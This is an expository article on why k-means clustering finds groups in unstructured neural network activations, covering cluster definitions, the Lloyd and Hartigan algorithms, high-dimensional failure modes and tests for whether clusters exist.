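# Why k-means finds clusters in unstructured neural network activations, and how to test whether clusters exist

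## Activations, partitions and clusters

K-means clustering divides a set of data points into k groups, where k is chosen by the user. It searches for the division that keeps points as close as possible to the mean, or centroid, of their own group. Researchers often run it on neural network activations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces as it processes an input. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes k-means as a method that extracts "latent concepts" from the internal states of language models with little computation, but may produce less coherent concepts than slower methods.

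K-means returns ten groups whenever the user asks for ten, so splitting a layer's activations into ten groups does not by itself show that the layer holds ten kinds of thing.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the language model gpt-oss-20b reason its way through a small maze and recorded one activation of 2,880 numbers for each sentence of its reasoning. They ran k-means with k = 12 on the activations of 25,000 sentences. They also tried HDBSCAN, which forms groups only where points lie densely, but it left 77.1% of the sentences ungrouped. They chose k-means partly because it assigns every sentence to a group. The twelve groups only weakly matched labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the maze or solving it. The overlap was 0.131 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect match), so they referred to the groups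 by number and did not treat them as categories of meaning. Neither the 77.1% nor the 0.131 shows whether the activations separate into twelve kinds of sentence, because HDBSCAN's output depends on its settings and the k-means groups could follow a distinction that the labels missed.

### The activation matrix

A layer's activations form a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit, or neuron. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) calls this table the activation matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the number that unit j produced for input i. In a language model, a row often belongs to a single token (a word or piece of a word), or to an average over the tokens of a sentence, as in the maze study.

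One can cluster the rows to look for groups of inputs that the layer represents similarly, or cluster the columns to look for groups of units that respond alike. Finding one kind of group does not show whether the other exists. Suppose half the inputs are computer code and half are prose, and each unit's activation shifts by its own amount when the input is code, some strongly upward, some hardly at all, some downward. The rows then fall into two groups, while the columns can vary smoothly from one extreme to the other. Or suppose the inputs vary smoothly in both politeness and technicality, and half the units respond to politeness and the other half to technicality. The columns then fall into two groups, and the rows form one continuous cloud.

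Studies that cluster columns also have their own ways of checking the result. *FlowGenesis* (2026) groups units into at most five clusters by how strongly their responses correlate on part of a sample of 1,000 test examples, then recomputes the correlations on the other part to see whether the groups persist. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) removes groups of neurons from the network to see whether its predictions change. The question about ten kinds of thing concerns rows, and a researcher cannot remove a group of inputs from a layer in the same way, so testing for clusters of rows depends much more on the geometry of the points.

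Each row is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units, so the maze study's sample is a cloud of 25,000 points in 2,880 dimensions. Such a cloud can't be viewed directly, so statisticians summarize it. The mean is its centre. The variance of a unit is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two units is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance matrix lists the covariances of all pairs of units, with the variances along its diagonal, and describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction.

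The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Okcu and colleagues kept the first 100 principal components before clustering, which retained 77.84% of the total variance. The standard model of a cloud with a given mean and covariance is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, which extends the bell curve to many dimensions. It is densest at the mean and thins out in every direction, and points of equal density form ellipsoids around the mean.

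### Three senses of "cluster"

A partition is any division of the points into groups. Postal districts, for example, partition a city whether or not its buildings stand in separate neighbourhoods. A cluster is a group that exists in the data regardless of how anyone divides the points, and statisticians define this in several exact ways.

One starts from how the data arose. In a mixture distribution, chance first picks one of k component distributions, component j with probability πⱼ, and then draws a point from it. The density of the whole, meaning how thickly points lie at each place x, is

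f(x) = π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x) + … + πₖfₖ(x).

On this view, the clusters are the components, and every point belongs to the component it came from, even if nobody can tell which one.

Another approach defines clusters by the density of the points alone, regardless of their origins. A cluster is the region around a peak, or mode, of the density, and two peaks mark separate clusters when every path between them passes through a region of lower density.

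Clusters can also be defined by distances within the dataset, without reference to a distribution, as compact groups that lie far apart. *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions* (Ben-David, 2015) collects several exact versions of this definition. Under α-centre stability, every point must be closer to its own centroid than to any other by a factor of more than α. Under ε-separatedness, the k-means cost (the total squared distance from points to their centroids) of the best division into k groups must be less than ε² times that of the best division into k − 1 groups. With ε = 0.1, going from nine groups to ten would have to reduce the cost by more than 99%. These conditions can be very strict. Ben-David calculates that one guarantee of fast clustering holds only when the distance between the two nearest centroids is at least 200 times the average distance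 from a point to its own centroid.

Activations do sometimes form well-separated groups. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted each of 100 concepts into a model's internal state at each of ten positions in turn. The resulting activations largely overlapped at one layer but formed ten separate groups at the next, one for each position, in all three model families. Each plotted point is an average over 30 repetitions, which reduces the scatter within groups and makes the gaps look wider than they would for single inputs. Still, the groups match the ten positions chosen for the experiment. Someone who runs k-means on activations from ordinary text usually has no known grouping to compare the clusters with.

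### Two components, one peak

The three senses can give different answers for the same data. Consider a mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians with equal weight, standard deviation 1, and means at −a and +a. The density is symmetric around 0, so its slope there is zero, and its second derivative there is (a² − 1) times a positive number. If a is greater than 1, the density curves upward at 0, which is the bottom of a valley between two peaks. If a is less than 1, the only peak is at 0, even though the mixture has two components. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017) gives the general rule that such a mixture has a single peak if and only if the means are no more than two standard deviations apart.

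With a = 0.8, the means are 1.6 standard deviations apart. The density is 0.290 at the midpoint and 0.255 at each mean, so the data are densest halfway between the two means. With a = 1.5, the density is lower at the midpoint (0.130) than at the means (0.202). The data with a = 0.8 therefore contain two clusters in the mixture sense but one in the density sense. They also contain no pair of compact and separated groups, because a large sample has many points near the midpoint that are about equally far from both centroids. Even a split exactly halfway between the true means would put 21% of these points on the wrong side.

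More data would not resolve the disagreement. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, point out that a density like this supports two hypotheses, one with two normally distributed groups and another with a single non-normal group. Both describe the same curve, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the subject. In an example with real data, they fitted a three-component mixture to four measurements per skull from male Egyptian skulls dated to about 4000, 3300 and 1850 BC, with thirty skulls from each period. The fitted mixture had a single peak, even though it had one component for each period.

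Ray and Lindsay also extend the rule to many dimensions. Two Gaussians with equal weights, means μ₁ and μ₂, and the same covariance matrix Σ produce two peaks exactly when (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁) exceeds 4. This is the one-dimensional rule with distance measured relative to the spread in each direction. Checking a layer's units one at a time therefore cannot rule out clusters. For example, suppose a layer has 2,880 uncorrelated units, each with standard deviation 1, and two kinds of input whose means differ by 0.1 in every unit. A histogram of any single unit has one peak. But the squared distance over all the units is 2,880 × 0.01 = 28.8, well above 4, so the full cloud has two peaks about 5.4 standard deviations apart. Real units are correlated, which can make the separation much smaller or larger.

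Counting peaks can give too few components, and when the components differ in shape, it can also give too many. Améndola and colleagues give an example of two long, thin Gaussians in the plane that overlap at one end, like the strokes of an L. The mixture has a peak near each mean and a third where the two overlap.

### Unclustered does not mean featureless

A cloud with no clusters in any of these senses can still hold a lot of information. If a layer represents how positive a review is on a smooth scale, its activations may form one long cloud, with angry reviews at one end, delighted ones at the other and lukewarm ones in between. The first principal component might track sentiment very well. K-means with k = 3 would cut the cloud into negative, middling and positive groups, and a researcher who read examples from each would find that the groups made sense, but so would the five groups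 produced with k = 5. The cloud may also bend, so that no single straight direction follows the scale, without separating into clusters.

The maze study gives an example of such graded information. Okcu and colleagues trained a readout to predict a continuous quantity from the activations: how decided the model was among its four possible moves. On held-out data, the rank correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. This result does not require the activations to fall into groups.

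Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, makes a similar point about social class. A society can be unequal without any clear boundary between its classes, and the classes can still be a convenient way to describe the inequality. Conversely, the distinction between men and women is meaningful, but their answers to an attitude survey may not differ at all, let alone form two clusters. Clusters in a layer are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the layer to represent a category that people care about.

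### Choosing a cluster concept

The statistician Christian Hennig argues that when the senses of "cluster" disagree, the researcher has to choose between them, and no method can make that choice. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) describes a distribution in the plane that is a mixture of five Gaussians, has four density peaks and forms three regions of high density at a suitable cutoff. K-means with k = 5 divides it in yet another way. None of these answers is the true one in general. Hennig lists thirteen properties that people may want from clusters, including small distances within groups, gaps between groups, stability and roughly equal sizes, and notes that they often conflict. K-means optimises how well centroids represent their members, and its criterion does not measure gaps between groups.

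Hennig separates "realist" aims of clustering, where the groups should correspond to some real structure, from "constructive" aims, where the user needs to divide the data for a practical purpose. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) has a constructive aim. It uses k-means to group neurons with similar weights, then replaces each group with a single neuron to make the network smaller. The grouping is good if the smaller network works, whether or not the neurons form natural kinds. Someone who concludes from ten groups that a layer distinguishes ten kinds of input has a realist aim, and must also show that the groups correspond to real structure.

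Researchers can choose to define clusters by density, but whether the density has a valley depends on the data, so even on Hennig's view, stating a definition isn't enough to make any partition a set of clusters. Hennig and Lin (2018), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, explicitly separate whether "real" clustering exists from what constitutes a cluster. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, ask for correspondence to observable reality as well as openness about one's choices. In some cases the choice of definition hardly matters. K-means will split a single Gaussian even though it has one component, one peak and no gap, and Adolfsson, Ackerman and Brownstein (2018), in *To Cluster, or Not to Cluster*, give it as a clear example of data without clusters.

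Testing whether the data contain clusters requires a null model, which describes what the data would look like without them. Hennig and Lin fit such a model to the real data, draw many artificial datasets from it, cluster each one by the method used on the real data, and score the results with the same quality measure. The p-value is the probability, if the null model were true, of a score at least as good as the real one. They estimate it as (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of artificial datasets and b is the number that score at least as well as the real data. If 12 of 999 do so, the estimated p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The p-value is not the probability that the data have no clusters, and a large one does not prove that clusters are absent, since the sample may be too small or the quality measure badly chosen.

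A small p-value is evidence against the null model, but the null model can be wrong for reasons unrelated to clusters. Hennig and Lin warn that data often have structure that a simple model leaves out, such as dependence between neighbouring observations. Activations are likely to have plenty of such structure. Okcu and colleagues drew their sample from 153,622 sentences, which came from only 95 runs through the maze, so many of the sentences share a context. A null model that treated every sentence as an independent draw could be rejected for that reason alone.

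## Why k-means always returns the number of groups requested

K-means looks for the partition with the smallest within-cluster sum of squares. If S₁, …, Sₖ are the groups and μ₁, …, μₖ their centroids, this quantity is

W = Σⱼ Σ_{x in Sⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²,

where ‖x − μⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance from a point to the centroid of its group. K-means only compares partitions into k groups with other partitions into k groups. Leaving the data whole would be the natural way to report that there are no clusters, but it is not among the options unless the user asks for k = 1.

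Letting the method pick k by minimising W would not help. Write T for the total sum of squares, which adds up the squared distances of all n points from the overall mean. When a cut divides the data into groups of n₁ and n₂ points,

T = W + (n₁n₂/n)‖μ₁ − μ₂‖².

The last term is never negative, so the cut lowers W whenever the two parts have different means, as almost any two parts do. Splitting a group within a larger partition has the same effect. The smallest achievable W therefore keeps falling as k rises, and it reaches zero when every point has its own group.

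### Lloyd's algorithm

Finding the best partition exactly is hard. Clément and Steinerberger (2026), in *An Effective Variant of the Hartigan k-Means Algorithm*, note that the problem is NP-hard even for two groups, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Most software settles for an approximate search that Stuart Lloyd described in 1957:

1. Choose k starting centroids, for example k data points picked at random.
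2. Assign every point to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

Step 2 cannot raise W, because it assigns each point to the nearest center. Step 3 cannot raise W, because the mean of a group is the location with the smallest total squared distance to its members. There are only finitely many partitions, so the search must stop. As *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) explains, it stops at a local optimum, a partition that these two steps cannot improve, though a better one may exist.

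No step in k-means can return "no clusters". Step 2 gives every point a label from 1 to k, and step 4 checks only whether the labels have changed, not whether there are gaps between the groups. Occasionally a centroid loses all its points, which leaves fewer than k groups. *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Silva-Sánchez and Lederman, 2025) calls this a degenerate state and points out that moving almost any point into the empty group would lower W. Programs usually treat an empty group as a fault and restart it elsewhere in the data.

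With six evenly spaced points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and starting centroids at 0 and 1, k-means first puts the point at 0 in one group and the other five points in a second. The centroids move to 0 and 3. The point at 1 then switches to the left group, and the centroids move to 0.5 and 3.5. The point at 2 is now 1.5 away from both. If tied points stay where they are, the algorithm stops with the groups {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. W, the sum of squared distances from the points to their centroids, has fallen from 17.5 for the undivided data to 5.5, a reduction of 69%, even though the gaps between neighboring points are all equal.

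### How much variance a cut removes from unclustered data

When the statistical programming language R prints k-means results, it includes the share of T that the partition has removed, often called the variance explained by the clusters. A short calculation gives the value of this share for data without clusters.

Points spread uniformly along a line of length L have variance L²/12. Cutting the line in the middle gives two lines of length L/2, each with variance L²/48, so the cut reduces the variance within each group by 75%.

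For a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best split into two groups is at the mean. The centroids of the two halves lie σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, on either side of the mean. The variance between the centroids is the square of this distance, (2/π)σ², so the split removes 2/π, or about 64%, of the total variance.

In d dimensions, a flat cut through a Gaussian cloud can do the same along one direction only. A round Gaussian has equal variance in every direction, so the direction of the cut does not matter, and the share removed is 2/(πd). A stretched Gaussian offers a choice. The cut removes 2/π of the variance in the direction it crosses, so it removes most by crossing the first principal component. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) states the result as a theorem:

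W/T = 1 − (2/π) · λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λ₁ is the variance along the first principal component and the sum is the variance along all of them. This ratio W/T is the cluster index, which one test for clusters uses as its statistic. If the first component holds 20% of a layer's variance, two groups will remove 12.7% of it, and no other feature of the Gaussian affects the figure.

The table compares these values with those for two mixtures from the discussion of density peaks. One has components three standard deviations apart on a line. The other has two kinds of input whose means differ by 0.1 in each of 2,880 uncorrelated units.

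| Data (large sample) | Density peaks | Variance removed by two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a line | None | 75.0% |
| Two Gaussians on a line, means 3 standard deviations apart | Two | 74.7% |
| One Gaussian on a line | One | 63.7% |
| One Gaussian, first component holding 20% of the variance | One | 12.7% |
| Two Gaussians in 2,880 dimensions, means 5.4 standard deviations apart | Two | 0.25% |
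| One round Gaussian in 2,880 dimensions | One | 0.022% |

K-means removes a slightly larger share of the variance from a uniform line than from a mixture with two clear peaks. It removes fifty times as large a share from an unclustered, stretched cloud as from two well-separated groups in many dimensions. The share of variance removed is therefore no evidence for or against clusters. It mostly reflects how much of the total variance lies along a few directions.

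Small samples further increase the share of variance that the groups explain. If n points are randomly assigned to k groups, the groups explain (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the total variance on average. For 40 groups and 400 points, that is 9.8%, before any algorithm improves the partition.

The formula for a stretched cloud also predicts where k-means will cut. In the earlier example of reviews on a smooth scale of sentiment, k-means with two groups will roughly separate negative reviews from positive ones, provided that nothing else varies as much. If the largest source of variation is a token's position in the text, it will separate early tokens from late ones. In both cases, runs from different starting points would probably agree on the partition, because the cloud has only one longest direction. Agreement between runs shows only that the search keeps finding the same minimum, which can happen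 whether the data form clusters or a continuum. In a round Gaussian no direction is longest, so the cut depends on the starting centroids and on random variation in the sample.

### More groups on the same continuum

If points are spread uniformly along a line, dividing the line into k equal segments leaves 1/k² of the variance within the groups, so ten groups remove 99% of the variance. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, the best three groups remove 81% and the best ten remove nearly 98%.

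The decline is much slower in more dimensions. Suppose points fill a D-dimensional cube evenly, and someone divides it into k smaller cubes. Each small cube has sides k^(−1/D) times as long as the original's. Variance scales with the square of length, so the share that remains is

k^(−2/D).

Slightly better shapes than cubes exist, and other smooth distributions change the constant in front, but the exponent stays the same for large k. Halving the length of every side reduces the within-group variance to a quarter. This takes two groups on a line, four on a square, 1,024 in ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ in a hundred.

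D here is the number of directions in which the data really extend, which can be far smaller than the number of units in a layer. Activations that lie close to a curved two-dimensional sheet would follow the rate for D = 2, even in a layer of thousands of units. The formula applies only when the groups are small compared with the cloud's extent in all D directions. With a few groups and a stretched cloud, k-means mostly cuts the cloud into parallel slices across its longest direction. In both cases, W falls as k grows even though no value of k is the true number of clusters, which matters when looking for an elbow in the curve.

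K-means is useful even when the data has no clusters. *Principal Graphs and Manifolds* (2008) describes its centroids as principal points, the k points that approximate a dataset with the smallest mean squared distance. Lloyd devised the method for quantisation, which replaces a continuous signal with a limited number of levels. A low W means that k points approximate the data well, and a continuous signal can have a very low W with enough levels.

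### Hartigan's algorithm

All of this concerns the best partition, which Lloyd's algorithm does not always find. In the example with six points, it stopped at W = 5.5. Moving the point at 2 into the left group would have given {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, with W = 4. The algorithm did not move the point because it was equally close to both centroids. The move would have reduced W because the left centroid would have shifted towards its new member and the right centroid towards its remaining points.

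John Hartigan's algorithm, from 1975, takes this into account. Telgarsky and Vattani (2010), in *Hartigan's Method*, summarise it as selecting a point and reassigning it optimally. Moving x from group i, with nᵢ members, to group j, with nⱼ members, lowers W by

nᵢ/(nᵢ − 1) · ‖x − μᵢ‖² − nⱼ/(nⱼ + 1) · ‖x − μⱼ‖².

The algorithm makes the move if this number is positive, updates both centroids immediately, and continues until no single move helps. For the point at 2, the formula gives (4/3)(2.25) − (2/3)(2.25) = 1.5, which is the difference between 5.5 and 4.

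Lloyd's algorithm stops at every partition where Hartigan's does, and also at some where Hartigan's would continue. Clément and Steinerberger ran both from random starts on 30 features measured from each of 569 breast tumours. For ten groups, the average W was 5.42 × 10⁷ with Lloyd's algorithm and 1.12 × 10⁷ with Hartigan's. This gap is unusually wide, as they give 5–10% as the typical improvement. They also note that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, runs Lloyd's algorithm, while R's k-means function uses a version of Hartigan's.

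Hartigan's algorithm also cannot return "no clusters" as an answer. It never moves the last point out of a group, so the number of groups never falls below the number requested.

### Starting partitions that never change

With groups of 1,000 points, the two algorithms apply almost the same rule, since 1,000/999 and 1,000/1,001 are both close to 1. The difference affects only points near a boundary between groups, but in high dimensions nearly every point can be close enough to a boundary to be affected.

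If we randomly split a sample from a single round Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d dimensions into two groups of c points, the average squared distance from a point to the other group's centroid is d(1 + 1/c). The d comes from the scatter of the point and the d/c from the scatter of the centroid. The average squared distance to its own group's centroid is smaller, d(1 − 1/c), because including the point when computing the centroid shifts the centroid towards it. So each point tends to be closer to its own group's centroid, even though the groups were assigned at random.

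With 20 points in each group, the two averages are 1.05d and 0.95d. Chance variation hides this difference in low dimensions, but the difference grows in proportion to d and the chance variation only in proportion to √d. With n points in two equal groups, the average difference is √(d/n) times its standard deviation. For 40 points, that is half a standard deviation in 10 dimensions and five standard deviations in 1,000 dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, Lloyd's algorithm would almost always find every point already assigned to its nearest centroid and return the random partition unchanged.

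*Hartigan's K-Means Versus Lloyd's K-Means* (Slonim, Aharoni and Crammer, 2013) identified noisy problems in which any random partition is a local minimum for Lloyd's algorithm, and therefore a fixed point, meaning that the algorithm leaves it unchanged. Silva-Sánchez and Lederman later proved a stronger version of this result, and *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to Hartigan's method.

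Both proofs concern data that have clusters. The two centres are random, with variance 1 in each dimension, and each point is its centre plus round Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each dimension. The most favourable start for Lloyd's algorithm is a partition with only one point in the wrong group. If the noise is strong enough, the algorithm leaves even that point there, because the point shifts the wrong group's centroid towards itself, and this effect outweighs the difference between the true centres. For 40 points in two equal groups, this happens on average once σ² exceeds 18.05.

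Such data can be easy to cluster. With σ² = 20 and 4,096 dimensions, the two centres are typically about 20 standard deviations apart, ten times the distance at which two peaks first appear. Silva-Sánchez and Lederman recovered the groups in problems of this kind by checking whether each point's score on the first principal component was positive or negative.

Lederman and colleagues prove that if σ² exceeds n and d is large compared with n³, then with probability approaching 1 every partition except very unbalanced ones is a fixed point of Lloyd's algorithm. Their bound on the chance that a given point moves shrinks roughly like exp(−d/(4n²)). The condition on d involves n³ because this bound must stay small when multiplied by the number of points, n, and the number of partitions, 2ⁿ, which requires d/(4n²) to exceed about 0.69n.

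Hartigan's weights cancel the pull exactly, because multiplying 1 − 1/c by c/(c − 1) gives 1, and so does multiplying 1 + 1/c by c/(c + 1). The noise then contributes equally to both sides of the comparison, so on average only the difference between the true centres determines whether a point moves. Lederman and colleagues prove that when d is large compared with nσ⁴, the probability that Hartigan's algorithm has no incorrect fixed points approaches 1. It then ends at the true clusters from nearly any start.

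That guarantee requires the data to contain two clusters. When a single round Gaussian is partitioned at random, the average gain from moving a point is zero, so about half the points would each lower the k-means objective W if moved to the other group. Hartigan's algorithm keeps making these chance improvements until no move lowers W, and it returns two groups even though the data contain only one cluster.

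### From the theorem to large sets of activations

The theorem does not apply to any activation set of a useful size. A layer with 4,096 units satisfies d = n³ when n is 16. With the constants from Silva-Sánchez and Lederman's threshold, n is between 11 and 18, depending on the noise. A set of 25,000 activations, the number in the maze study, would need more than 10¹³ dimensions.

Lloyd's algorithm may still work poorly on larger sets, because the condition is only a sufficient one, and Lederman and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative. The condition also covers nearly all partitions, but only the few from which the algorithm starts matter to a researcher. For a round Gaussian, the ratio √(d/n) roughly indicates the risk from those starting partitions. With 400 points in 4,096 dimensions, the ratio is 3.2, and fewer than one of the 400 points would be expected to leave a random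 starting group. With 25,000 points in 2,880 dimensions, it is 0.34, and about 37% of the points would move at the first step.

K-means is probably less likely to get stuck on real activations than these figures suggest, because their variance is uneven. For a Gaussian with variances λ₁, …, λ_d along its principal components, d is replaced by (λ₁ + … + λ_d)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²), which is at most 25 if one component holds a fifth of the variance. Asking for many groups makes k-means more likely to get stuck, since each point has more influence on the centroid of a small group. With tens of thousands of activations and a dozen groups, the risk that k-means gets stuck where it started is generally less of a concern than the risk that it searches efficiently and divides a continuum into groups. Both are concerns when clustering a few hundred averaged activations.

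Silva-Sánchez and Lederman drew 40 points from two clusters, 100 times for each combination of dimension and noise. Beyond some point, adding dimensions made Lloyd's algorithm worse at recovering the clusters, even though each new dimension added information about them. The results improved when the data was first reduced to four principal components. The decline was steepest when the algorithm started from random partitions and milder when it started from k-means++, which spreads out the starting centroids. In similar simulations by Lederman and colleagues, Lloyd's algorithm stopped after one iteration on average when the dimension was high.

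Lederman and colleagues also tested real data, running each algorithm from 500 starts and keeping the partition with the lowest W. One dataset contained 400 photographs of 40 people's faces, with 4,096 pixels each. That is far fewer than the about 64 million dimensions the theorem would require for 400 points, yet Lloyd's best W was still 5% higher than Hartigan's. Lloyd's partition matched the 40 identities only slightly less well, scoring 0.74 against Hartigan's 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match.

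The other sets were newsgroup posts, represented by 5,000 word features. For 200 posts from two newsgroups, one on atheism and one on computer graphics, Lloyd's best partition had W = 193.72 and Hartigan's had W = 193.46. The match with the true newsgroups was 0.27 for Lloyd's partition and 0.54 for Hartigan's. W, the quantity that k-means minimises, differed by about 0.1% while the match doubled, so in data like these W is a very poor indicator of whether a partition has found the real categories.

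## The assumption of round clusters of similar size

Minimising W can miss real categories because W favours round groups that are about as wide as their neighbours and contain about as many points. K-means users never have to state this assumption, but deriving the method from a Gaussian mixture makes it explicit.

### K-means as the limit of a Gaussian mixture

Take a mixture of k Gaussians in which component j has weight πⱼ and mean μⱼ, and every component has the same variance σ² in every direction. Each component is then a round cloud, and all the clouds are equally wide. The probability that a point x came from component j, called the component's responsibility for x, is

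rⱼ(x) = πⱼ exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖²/2σ²) / Σᵢ πᵢ exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖²/2σ²).

The usual way to fit such a mixture is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It computes the responsibilities from the current means, moves each mean to the average of all the points weighted by its group's responsibility for each point, and repeats. EM lets each point belong partly to every group, but otherwise alternates in the same way as Lloyd's algorithm.

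As σ² shrinks, the nearest component takes nearly all the responsibility for a point. If a point's squared distances from two means are 4 and 5 and the weights are equal, the nearer component has a responsibility of 62% when σ² = 1 and 99.3% when σ² = 0.1. When σ² = 0.01, the other component's share is about 2 × 10⁻²². Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, show that the two steps of EM become the two steps of k-means as σ² approaches 0. Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2016), in *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails*, add that the weights lose all influence in this limit. Making the farther component a hundred times heavier multiplies its odds by 100, which hardly matters when σ² = 0.01 and the odds against it are 5 × 10²¹ to 1.

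If the weights are equal, assigning points doesn't require the limit. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* notes that the most probable component is then the one with the nearest centre, whatever the value of σ².

Unlike k-means, the mixture can fit unclustered data as one group. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez, 2026) proves that putting all k means at the centre of the data is a local optimum for the mixture when σ² is larger than the variance of the data in every direction. But this depends on the spread of the data, not on whether it has clusters. If the user sets σ² below the variance along the first principal component, that arrangement is no longer an optimum, even for a single stretched Gaussian.

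The derivation also explains the shape of the groups. Points on the boundary between two groups are equally far from both centroids. In the equation ‖x − μ₁‖² = ‖x − μ₂‖², the term ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(μ₂ − μ₁) · (x − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) = 0.

The boundary between two clusters is a flat surface that bisects the line between their centroids at right angles. If the components had different covariances, the squared terms would not cancel and the boundary would usually curve. If they had different weights at a fixed σ², the boundary would move towards the lighter component by σ² ln(π₁/π₂)/D, where D is the distance between the means.

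K-means can find the true clusters even when the assumption fails. Raykov and colleagues generated three non-overlapping elliptical clusters of different shapes and sizes, and k-means recovered them perfectly. But the assumption makes it possible to guarantee a good result under some conditions. *The Informativeness of K-Means for Learning Mixture Models* (2017) proves that for large samples from round, sufficiently separated Gaussians, any partition that minimises W is probably close to the true one. The separation must be wider when some components hold few of the points.

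### Long clusters, unequal clusters and rings

K-means can cut across two long parallel clusters instead of separating them. Consider two equally large Gaussian clusters lying side by side in the plane. Each has standard deviation 10 along its length and 1 across it, and their centres are 6 apart across the width, so there are two density peaks with an almost empty strip between them. The total variance is 100 along the length and 10 across it. Separating the clusters removes 9 of these 110 units, or 8%. Cutting both clusters in half across their length removes 2/π of the variance along the length, which is about 64 units, or 58% of the total. The crosswise cut therefore has the lower W, although each of the resulting groups contains half of each cluster. The centres would have to be about 16 apart before separating the clusters gave the lower W.

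The correct partition is still a local optimum here, because nearly every point is closest to its own cluster's centroid. A run that started near this partition would stay there. But the standard practice is to run k-means many times and keep the result with the lowest W, which would discard that run.

K-means can move away from the correct clusters even when it starts from them. Raykov and colleagues drew 4,000 points from three elliptical clusters of equal size, with negligible overlap and one cluster rotated relative to the others. They started k-means from the true assignment, but its final partition scored 0.56 on normalised mutual information, where 0 means no relation to the true groups and 1 means a perfect match.

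K-means can split a large cluster instead of separating it from a small one. Suppose 990 points lie around 0 on a line and 10 points lie around 8, both with standard deviation 1. Almost anyone would see the small cluster on a plot, but separating it removes only 39% of the variance because it holds so few of the points. A cut at about 0.25, through the middle of the large cluster, removes 47%. K-means therefore returns one group with about 600 points and another with about 400, including all ten from the small cluster. If the small cluster were at 10 instead of 8, separating it would remove more variance than splitting the large one, and k-means would favor the correct partition.

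A difference in width causes a different error, in which k-means assigns part of the wide cluster to the narrow one. For example, suppose two clusters have equally many points, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, the other with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. A boundary midway between the means, at 5, puts 10.6% of the wide cluster in the wrong group. Those points pull the narrow group's centroid towards them, so the boundary moves further into the wide cluster. It settles at about 4.2, with 14.5% of the wide cluster on the wrong side. The best single cut, at about 7.5, would misplace 3% of the wide cluster.

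Raykov and colleagues found that k-means did poorly on two-dimensional data when clusters differed in number of points or in width. When three equally wide clusters held 69%, 29% and 2% of the points, k-means split the largest, and its normalized mutual information with the true clusters was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. When the clusters had equal numbers of points but different widths, the score was 0.57.

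Suppose half the points form a thin ring of radius 10, and the other half form a round cluster at its centre with standard deviation 1. The two groups have the same mean, so separating them removes none of the variance. No flat boundary could separate them either. The best partition into two groups puts an arc with about 41% of the ring in one group, and the rest of the ring and the central cluster in the other. This removes 28% of the variance. As with a round Gaussian, any rotation of this cut is equally good, so the choice of arc is arbitrary.

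If there is only the ring, k-means with two groups cuts it into two half circles. Rings occur in language models. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the activations for days of the week tend to form a circle. K-means would divide that circle into two runs of neighbouring days.

### Coordinates with very large values

A few extreme points can also distort the partition. Raykov and colleagues added two pairs of outliers to three round, equal, well-separated clusters. With k = 3, k-means put one pair of outliers in its own group and merged two of the real clusters.

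Language models routinely produce such outliers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured the largest activation values in several models. They reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but rose gradually to only 30–40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance in those layers. The other models needed hundreds of components to reach the same share.

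The large values, often called massive activations, appear in a few fixed coordinates and on a few kinds of token. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them on the first tokens of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they arise in a few early layers and then persist, because later layers add to an activation rather than replacing it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once an activation vector with these values has formed in Qwen3-4B, its length and direction stay almost the same through the middle layers, and its direction hardly varies between inputs.

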